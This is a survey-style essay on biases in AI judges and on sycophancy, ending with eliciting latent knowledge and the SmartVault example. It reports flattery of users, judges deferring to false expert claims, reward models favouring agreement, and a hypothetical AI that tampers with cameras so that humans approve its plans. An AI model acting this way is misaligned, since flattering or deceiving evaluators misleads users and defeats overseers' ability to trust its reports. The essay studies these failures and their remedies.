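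*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a baseline that works much like excess bias. It measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model of about the same ability. This comparison removes the effect of confusion on difficult questions, which could account for some apparent self-preference. *UDA* (2025) reports that self-preference ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of chat questions, so some judges underrated their own answers.

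None of these results shows what would happen if the judge had to predict a physician's ranking. A model that treats more tests as better medicine may well predict that physicians would agree. But it may also have learned that physicians worry about unnecessary tests, and predicting their ranking would then use knowledge that its own ranking left out.

### Remedies for either question

Developers can reduce some biases without settling which question is better. To correct for order, they can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives answer A a 60% chance when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 50%, and the advantage of coming first disappears. This doubles the number of judgments and doesn't reduce length bias or self-preference. It also can't make an unsure judge competent. Baig and colleagues averaged over both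 orders, and the models whose probabilities changed most after a swap still tended to agree less with the researchers.

Hiding authorship has had mixed results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written answers, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. But when selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

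In the medical study, hiding the names barely changed self-preference, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, on 200 questions. A medical answer still has its author's style and clinical opinions after the name is removed, and Ansari and colleagues suspect that such features cause most of the self-preference. Hiding names takes little effort and is worth doing, but it probably works best when the output has little style. Removing the rubric did not help either, as self-preference was 1.26 places without it.

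A third option is to correct the judge, and the right correction does depend on the question. In the invented example, a developer who wants a judgment of quality should remove all 12 points that padding adds to the judge's own verdicts, while one who wants a prediction should remove only the 10 points of excess bias and keep the other 5.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they retrained their reward models with added pairs in which an answer that people had chosen beat an answer with exaggerated length, jargon or structure. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60% to about 45%, closer to people's 34%. Their preference for structure fell by 10 points, although it had already matched people's, and their disagreement with people on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect from removing a preference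 the models shared with people.

Other methods adjust the judge's output without changing the judge, as Bridge does using human labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats judges as predictors of human preference and corrects their confidence separately for different groups of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family. If a judge gives its verdicts in such a group 80% confidence but people agree with only 65% of them, the correction lowers that confidence. The method reduced these errors in confidence and also improved the predictions.

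In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) correct for a model's tendency to give some numbers too often. They ask the model for random numbers on the scoring scale. When it then scores real text, they reduce the weight of the numbers it overused. If it picks 3 half the time on a five-number scale, instead of a fifth of the time, a full correction divides the weight of 3 by 2.5. With five small open models, this raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of two sentences, though most of the second gain came from one model. The correction also helped with judging how related two sentences were, but for ratings of chat answers the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

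Jain and colleagues tried to correct for judges that accept too much by using a veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. They also used human labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct the overall results. For example, suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. If it accepts 94% of a new model's comments, the share that is valid is (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%.

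The correction is sensitive to small errors, since one extra point of acceptance raises the estimate by almost five points. Jain and colleagues therefore combined all 14 judges. With labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, their estimate for a sixth was wrong by at most 1.2 points on average. The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the feedback. It also can't identify which comments are wrong, so a developer who wants to keep bad feedback from students still needs a judge that can recognize it.

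## Sycophancy toward the user and toward the imagined evaluator

Length, order and wording can bias a judge even when nobody cares which answer wins. Other biases come from what people want or think. In the pasta example, three kinds of pressure could push the judge toward B. The user might want B to win and write, "Answer B is mine, and I'm rather proud of it." The prompt might include a note that most earlier readers chose B. Or the developer might ask which answer the home cook would prefer, so that the judge is predicting the approval of an imagined evaluator.

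A good judge should treat the user's pride, earlier readers' choices and the home cook's taste differently. The user's pride is no evidence that B is better. Earlier readers' choices are weak evidence of quality, but strong evidence of what the next reader will choose. In a prediction question, the judge is being asked about the home cook's taste.

### When predicting approval becomes sycophancy

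The prediction that the home cook would choose B is accurate. It becomes sycophantic only when someone treats it as an assessment of quality. The judge can do this, and so can a developer who reports that B is the better answer or rewards a model for writing answers like it.

A prediction can also be sycophantic. Suppose the author of answer A asks whether the reviewers will like it, and they probably won't. A judge that says they will is flattering the author with a false forecast. Asking a judge to predict the human verdict therefore doesn't by itself stop it from telling users what they hope to hear.

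A judge that changes its verdict may be updating rationally rather than being sycophantic, because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that A is correct, and a person who is right 75% of the time says the answer is B. If their errors are independent, the odds on A fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, and the judge should still favour A, with 57% confidence. A judge that began at 60% should switch to B. To demonstrate sycophancy, a researcher has to show that the judge changed its confidence more than the evidence justified, or that it responded to something that was not evidence.

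### Rebuttals from the user

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether an argument persuades models more easily when it comes from a user. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Kim and Khashabi then picked questions on which another model had given a different answer, so that the original answer was correct about half the time. In the first condition, the user replied with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final answer. In the second, the models saw both answers side by side in a single prompt and were asked which was more accurate. The table shows how often the models chose the other model's answer, averaged over all eight.

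| Original answer | Rebuttal in a later turn | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.2% | 31.1% |
| Wrong | 66.4% | 55.7% |
| All | 56.1% | 43.6% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often to the user than in the side-by-side test, while GPT-4o-mini gave way less often. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its correct answers after a user's rebuttal, compared with 43.4% in the side-by-side test.

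The rebuttals hurt accuracy less than these figures suggest, because they also led models to correct more of their mistakes. With roughly half the original answers correct, the side-by-side test raised accuracy by about 12 points and the rebuttal by about 11. The conversation made models much more likely to change their answers but only slightly worse at choosing when to do so. Even with no user pressing them, models abandoned almost a third of their correct answers, so some of what looks like sycophancy is difficulty telling a good argument from a bad one.

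The wording of the user's message mattered more than its argument. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", models switched answers 84.5% of the time and abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers. When a more formal message asked them to assess the bare answer C, they switched 24.1% of the time. Models may have taken "should be" as an instruction rather than a claim to weigh, but a judge that follows such an instruction still gives the wrong verdict.

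A developer can avoid much of this by not letting the writer of an answer argue with the judge. If the writer has a serious objection, the developer can put it in a new prompt alongside the original answer, as Kim and Khashabi recommend.

### The user as one of the parties

A user can also influence a verdict without arguing for it. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", changing nothing else. Three small open models and GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether an attack had occurred, who had made it, and whose behaviour was more problematic.

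| Speaker renamed "Me" | Detected the attack | Identified the attacker | Blamed the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75.8% | 78.5% | 66.7% |
| The attacker | 75.0% | 72.0% | 58.5% |
| Someone else | 76.3% | 78.5% | 70.5% |

The new name hardly affected whether models detected an attack, but it made them less likely to blame the attacker. When Farzi and colleagues removed the attack from the transcript, the new name reduced blame slightly more, from 48.2% to 38.3%. The dataset has no correct answer for blame, since the other editor may have behaved worse overall, but changing the name shouldn't alter the verdict.

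Farzi and colleagues also report that 26.8% of verdicts blaming the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me". The figure was 40.6% with the attack removed. Much of this change is probably random, since in the detection task without the attack, 17.1% of correct verdicts changed even though the overall detection rate stayed the same.

Some of the effect may come from the word "Me" itself, which a model might avoid because it would seem to be naming itself. Renaming an innocent speaker "Me" improved models' identification of the attacker by up to 16.2 points in two-person conversations, but the gain was close to zero with six or more speakers. Avoidance of "Me", whether from awkwardness or favouritism, would explain this difference, because ruling out "Me" in a two-person conversation leaves only the attacker.

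*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting written replies to 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Seven models first commented on "the narrator's actions", then received the same post as a message from the user. Between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical judgments disappeared from the replies to the user. Shifts toward criticism were rare, at 4.0% for Llama and none for Claude. However, only the first prompt asked for an evaluation, which may partly explain why the models criticized users less.

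Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven small models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. Changing "I believe" to "They believe", which attributes the opinion to other people, was enough to reduce agreement. Claims of expertise had little effect, and no model's agreement differed by more than 4.4 points between a self-described beginner and an advanced user.

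This suggests that an absent person's opinion influences a model less than the user's does. But Wang and colleagues told the models what the absent people believed, whereas a model answering a prediction question has to work that out itself.

### Reports of what others decided

A judge's prompt may include third-party opinions, such as readers' votes, a colleague's note or a cheaper judge's verdict. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested such opinions on three models that return a choice or score with probabilities but no written explanation. The models compared 1,500 pairs each of jokes, helpful replies and summaries.

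Agrawal and Mamidi wrote "80% of previous readers preferred this option" above one text and put 20% above the other. They told the model to judge only the texts, then swapped the two figures and asked again. The claims were invented, so they contained no information about either text.

| Model | Shift toward the endorsed text (points, range over three tasks) | Joke choices changed by the swap | Joke choices changed by a plain repeat |
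|---|---|---|---|
| Clef Flash | 4.4 to 7.1 | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Jev | 12.7 to 13.7 | 22.0% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity Decider | 19.1 to 27.8 | 40.4% | 0.1% |

Perplexity Decider almost never changed its choice when asked the same question twice, yet it was the easiest to sway. Compared with a note that gave no figures, the endorsements lowered its agreement with human votes on jokes by 4.6 or 6.0 points, depending on which joke had the 80%. A report that an automated judge had selected one of the texts generally affected choices less than readers' endorsements did, but it could affect scores more. Perplexity Decider scored summaries 10.3 points higher on a 100-point scale after a favourable report from a judge than after an unfavourable one. When the reports came from readers, the difference was 6.9 points.

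These models were giving their own judgment and had been told to ignore the endorsements, so following the endorsements was a mistake. If the models had been asked to predict a reader's choice, following them could have been right. If 80% of similar readers really had preferred a joke, a judge could use that endorsement alone to predict the next reader's choice correctly 80% of the time.

Letting a judge check the facts for itself doesn't prevent sycophancy. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed its task. Each judge reached a verdict by majority over three assessments, then did the same with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note was false whenever the first verdict was correct,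 but it still overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts across four judges and five sets of tasks. A few of these changes may be due to chance, since majorities of three can still vary.

In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent because the expert had failed it. Brown and colleagues used another language model to classify such errors. It attributed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes to this pattern, in which the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the expert's unsupported claim.

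A note claiming that a fault existed swayed the judge far more than one instructing it to check for a fault. Confident wording swayed it more than hedged wording, and a domain expert's opinion more than an earlier AI judge's. A note that named a source without making a claim had no more effect than irrelevant text of the same length. A developer who suspects a particular fault should therefore ask the judge to look for it instead of saying it is there.

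Past verdicts can also sway a judge when they appear as examples, which developers often use to try to teach it a person's standards. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the mix of acceptances and rejections among the examples. When most were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% and 83.0% of answers on two datasets, 29.5 and 19.5 points more than human consensus. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of consensus. Brown and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry on four of their five sets of tasks, where false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. Neither direction seems to be consistently more dangerous.

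Developers can't rely on a judge's explanation to reveal what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges often changed their verdicts in response to superficial cues, such as a text's supposed source, without acknowledging those cues.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know

If a judge can't ignore who the user is, the developer can withhold that information. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, each with an account from each side. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, with one labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and the model had to choose between them. The researchers then swapped the labels and varied the order, so that any remaining difference came from which side was the user's.

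Both models tested usually favoured the user. Labelling a side as the user's raised the log odds that GPT-4.1 would support it by 9.3 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the shift was 16.1. Shifts this large are possible because models often put nearly all their probability on one word.

Christian and Mazor next asked the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which side was the user's, or to say what they would have answered if they hadn't known. None of these instructions worked well. Qwen still heavily favoured the user under all three. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which side was the user's or to imagine not knowing, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side, by 5.9 on the same scale.

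The better method was to consult a copy of the model that had seen the dispute with neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The models rarely did this effectively on their own, so Christian and Mazor supplied the copy's verdict. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 79% of the time, and its bias toward the user fell sharply. Some bias remained because GPT-4.1 followed the verdict more often when it favored the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%).

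Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as evidence that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since it had an unbiased verdict available and overruled it. That may be too strong, because the model had already read the labelled version and may have given the copy's verdict more weight when it matched an opinion that the labels had influenced. Either way, a developer who has the blinded copy's verdict has little reason to leave the final decision to a model that has seen which side is the user's.

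Blinding works only when the developer can remove the biasing information without losing anything the judge needs. Replacing "me" with "Person D" removes nothing relevant to most disputes, but the user's side is harder to hide when it is clear from the story who wrote it.

### How approval becomes a training signal

An imagined evaluator can influence a judge even when the prompt doesn't mention one, because developers often train models on human approval. The usual explanation is that people favour answers that agree with them, a reward model learns this preference, and a model trained with that reward model learns to agree.

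Much of the explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it examined. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In human preference data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

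Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can strengthen such a preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pursues reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If every answer that agrees with the user scores Δ more than every answer that corrects the user, this gives:

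> odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Suppose a user believes that a spoonful of salt will bring the boiling point back to 100 °C, and a model initially agrees 20% of the time. If 75% of reviewers prefer an answer that agrees, the reward model described earlier would set Δ at ln 3, so each unit of β triples the odds that the model agrees. It then agrees 43% of the time when β is 1, 69% when it is 2 and 87% when it is 3. The reward model has predicted the reviewers' preferences correctly, but a quarter of them preferred the correction, and the model gives it only 13% of the time when β is 3.

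The reward gap between correction and agreement depends on the average log odds across comparisons, so lopsided preferences count for more than narrow ones. One comparison in which 99% of people prefer the correction outweighs nine in which 60% prefer agreement. Errors that nearly everyone notices can therefore keep the reward higher for correction, even if agreement wins most of the close cases.

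Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the highest-scoring of several responses was chosen, increasing the number of responses produced more sycophancy on those questions and less on the others. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, but a model trained on them would learn to agree with the user on a large minority.

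*One Bias After Another* (2026) used a stricter test, limited to questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. Even when the user suggested that answer, the best reward models didn't always score it highest. A user's suggestion can apparently change a reward model's verdict in ways other than pulling it toward the suggested answer.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal,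 which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. It did not measure the effect of the ratings separately.

The tests before release had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users had responded well. The trial may well have predicted correctly that users would approve, but OpenAI was wrong to treat their approval as sufficient evidence that the model was good.

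Ratings of this kind may be especially risky because they come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that prompt writers are more likely than independent reviewers to reward answers that repeat their own misconceptions.

But sycophancy also comes from sources other than human approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Most of it came from the text the models first learned from and from the example answers developers used to teach them to follow instructions. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

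This doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose formula describes how training changes a tendency that already exists. Human approval may still be part of the cause, because developers often take example answers from existing models, which may have learned to please people during their own training. But a developer can't expect an unsycophantic judge just from skipping the preference stage.

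### Which question holds up better

None of these experiments put both questions to a judge under the same pressure, so any comparison between them is an inference. When the pressure comes from a user, asking what an absent reviewer would decide may help, because the user's wishes are irrelevant to that question and the judge can deliver bad news as someone else's opinion. The weaker effect of "They believe" is some evidence for this. But the user will still read the answer, and when Christian and Mazor had models predict the verdict they would give if they didn't know the user's side, much of the bias remained.

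If the judge is asked to predict the user's own choice, it will probably lean more toward the user's view, and it should. A user who says "I'm rather proud of answer B" has given strong evidence that they would choose B. The judge should predict B, but nobody should tell the user that an impartial judge preferred it.

If a judge is shown reported verdicts that are unreliable, asking for its own judgment works better than asking for a prediction, because it gives the judge a reason to discount them. That reason may not be enough, as Agrawal and Mamidi found with their models, so removing the reports is safer. A developer who wants a prediction should keep genuine reports from people similar to the reviewer and remove the rest.

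The imagined evaluator's influence is harder to remove than the user's, because training can leave it even in the verdicts a judge gives as its own. Asking the judge to predict a human verdict at least makes clear whose approval the answer describes.

A researcher could use Christian and Mazor's disputes to test user pressure directly, by asking a model which side it supports and then which side an outside mediator would support after reading both accounts with neutral labels. Any consistent shift in the predictions when the researcher swaps "my side" and "their side" would be excess bias. If the predictions shifted less than the model's own verdicts, naming an absent evaluator would have reduced the user's influence.

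## When the judge knows more than the human

A home cook who doubts the claim about salt can look it up. The prediction question and the own-judgment question differ most when the human evaluator can't check a claim this way, because the judge has information that the human can't see or wouldn't understand. To predict the human verdict correctly, the judge then has to ignore that information, even if it would change the verdict.

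Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows about things its developers can't observe.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs it in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
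2. People look at predicted footage and judge how good the outcome is, and a second model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one that should lead to footage people would rate highly.

The second model is an AI judge that predicts the human verdict. The system's actions may be too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only by the footage. If the judge's predictions are accurate, it therefore approves any plan that ends with a diamond on the screen, including plans in which the system swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

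But the predictor must have represented the trick in some form, because it predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the real one had gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a component called a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". The developer wants the model's own answer, not a forecast of what a viewer would say.

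### Two reporters with the same training score

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, such as break-ins simple enough to follow on camera. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right.

A direct translator reports what the model has represented as true. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

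| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| It disappears and the camera is deceived | A diamond | Yes | No |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. The reporters therefore have the same training error, so we can't use the labels to choose between them. They differ only in the third case, which people would label incorrectly.

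Human labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If people label 1,000 training cases and a trick fools them once, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels while the translator matches 999. Earlier sections described judges that learn to seek approval because their training labels are flawed, but the SmartVault shows that a judge could learn to predict people even when every label is correct.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a possible way to favor the translator over the simulator without new labels. When two situations produce the same footage, the simulator has to give the same answers in both, while the translator can give different ones. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter might also earn this reward by varying its answers for no good reason.

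### What the impossibility result proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem mathematically. In one example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. The engineer, as the evaluator, gives a best guess, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, so an honest model can still be wrong.

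They prove that, under some technical conditions, if a model can learn to anticipate an evaluator's mistakes, every model that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a piece of code has a bug but 80% sure that the engineer will miss it. Answering "correct" earns the reward 80% of the time, and the honest answer earns it only 20%. Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random tenth of the code, the correct label is still the best prediction of the engineer's label.

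The impossibility result itself concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. It rests on three assumptions:

- The reward depends only on whether the model's answers match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation outside the training data.
- Training is "indifferent", meaning that it may produce any model that earns the highest possible reward in training.

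Under these assumptions, training may produce a simulator, which says what the evaluator will say, instead of an honest model, which says what is true. In the proof, both give the same answers during training, so both earn the full reward. Their answers differ only later, for example on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference, since a method that may produce any model with a perfect score may produce a simulator. It may also produce an honest model, and the theorem gives no probability for either. The theorem only rules out a guarantee of honesty from feedback on answers alone.

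Real training may favour honesty, because it tends to produce patterns that are easier to learn, and honesty might be one of them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some, though not all, of the weaker models' errors. Friedl and colleagues suggest, as future work, that developers could base their feedback on a model's internal states as well as its answers.

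Their setting is easier than the real one in one respect. They assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so "the diamond" means the same thing to both. A real model might predict footage very well without any internal counterpart to a diamond, and then it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

### Looking for the truth inside a model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), an early test of the internal approach, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models that sometimes gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. Bob's errors followed simple rules, such as treating the largest city in a region as its capital, or accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained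 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets. Some prompts began "Does Bob think that", so the model was in effect predicting the verdict of a person who makes mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on prompts about Alice and tested them on prompts about Bob. Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a true item higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5.

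In the hardest test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and then used to predict the correct labels for Bob's hard ones. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's wrong labels and 0.87 for probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. It recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

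So the models contained the correct answer internally even while giving Bob's. But Mallen and colleagues had trained the same models to give correct answers for Alice, which may have made the correct answer unusually easy to find. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

Probes face the same ambiguity as the reporter in the SmartVault. Alice's answers are both the truth and what the model is about to output, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. In the middle layers, probes mostly followed the truth, while in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. A developer who didn't already know the right answers would have trouble telling which one a probe had learned to detect.

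### Predicting a better-informed person

A developer can also ask the judge to predict what the reviewer would decide after a discussion, with more time or with all the facts. The research-proposal benchmark described earlier used verdicts given after discussion as its labels. Such targets are between an ordinary prediction and the judge's own view, and people can still supply labels for many of them.

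The simplest change is to give people more time, but that makes labels expensive. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a video lecture whose errors take five hours of fact-checking to find. They tried to reduce the number of slow judgments they needed by adding much cheaper fast ones. More than 800 people estimated the probability that a statement was true, first within seconds and again after a few more minutes. Some statements compared quantities, such as the weight of a blue whale and 50,000 kilograms, and others were claims by politicians.

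The table shows how well different methods predicted the slow judgments. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Quantities | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, all slow judgments in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Same method, about 3% of them | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Always predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

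Removing nearly all the slow judgments eliminated only part of the best method's advantage, which is encouraging, although that advantage was small for political claims. The last row shows that reporting the truth with full confidence predicted people's considered judgments worse than saying 50% every time. Even with more time, people were far from ideal evaluators and often remained unsure or wrong. Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious limitations, partly because the extra time changed people's judgments less than the researchers had hoped.

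Giving evaluators the facts had a much larger effect in an experiment with shopping assistants. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A language model played the customer and judged the service. It judged one chatbot straight after the conversation, and the other after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had 8K resolution.

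Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two chatbots. The participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet it, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price.

| When the judge gave its verdict in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
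|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A judge that predicted those ratings perfectly would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled them, while one that predicted the ratings people gave after learning the outcome would have strongly preferred the other chatbot.

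The simulated outcomes came from a language model and could be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Their argument works well in a shop where a table lists every product's features. In the SmartVault, the simulated outcome would be more misleading camera footage unless the simulation could also reveal the tampering. Getting a model to reveal it is the ELK problem.

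A developer can also show people an argument instead of an outcome. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that asking people which option they prefer after considering a particular argument may be more accurate than asking for their preference directly. The home cook could read a short explanation of why a spoonful of salt hardly changes the boiling point, then choose again. The new label depends on who selects the argument, and a misleading argument could make it worse.

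Christiano and colleagues consider getting better-informed labels by having one person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. The operator would know about tricks that the viewers had missed, so a reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could still match every label by simulating a more thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a human could devise. It would fail only when the system used a trick that no human could think of.

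AI assistants could raise the standard further by teaching the operator new facts. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a related process, in which fast systems learn to predict human judgments made with more and more help. Each stage provides a real human verdict to learn from. Yet Christiano and colleagues argue that explaining everything a model has learned could take far more computation than training it did. Predicting how a protein folds, for example, may be much easier than explaining why it folds that way. Better labels would reduce the number of cases in which the simulator fails, but might not eliminate them.

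### Asking for an ideal evaluator's verdict

Harris and colleagues designed evaluation-conditioned training to go beyond the labels that people can provide. Each training prompt describes the evaluator behind the feedback, including the evaluator's flaws. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model has learned how verdicts depend on the evaluator and can extend the pattern to this better one.

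Harris and colleagues tested this on two tasks. For political writing, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with one of four editorial perspectives. They then asked the model to write under a new label, "UNBIASED", and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check whether Llama treated opposite positions equally.

The other task is closer to judging. Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and half the answers were wrong. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training:

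| Model's verdict | User's answer is correct | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | *s* |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

The label gave *s* as a percentage of its maximum, so the model received values from 33% to 100%. In the test, the label was 0%, meaning an evaluator who couldn't be swayed.

Harris and colleagues compared the method with training that used no labels and training that used shuffled labels, which no longer matched the feedback. They also reported results for the original models without any of this training.

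| Training | Even-handed writing | Accuracy on additions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 73.8% | 21.6% |

The last column appears to be a share of all the problems, so 47% means that the model accepted nearly every wrong answer. Correct labels clearly helped on both tasks. Shuffled labels failed, which shows that the improvement didn't come from the extra text in the prompt. But the method was unreliable on arithmetic. It worked in six of nine training runs, and the model stayed sycophantic in the other three.

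The rewards also made the arithmetic test easier than it sounds. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so about half the training examples rewarded accurate verdicts. The model had to extend a pattern from labels of 33% to 67% down to 0%, but the test didn't involve a new kind of evaluator. For the model trained without labels, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so the rewards gave it little incentive to improve.

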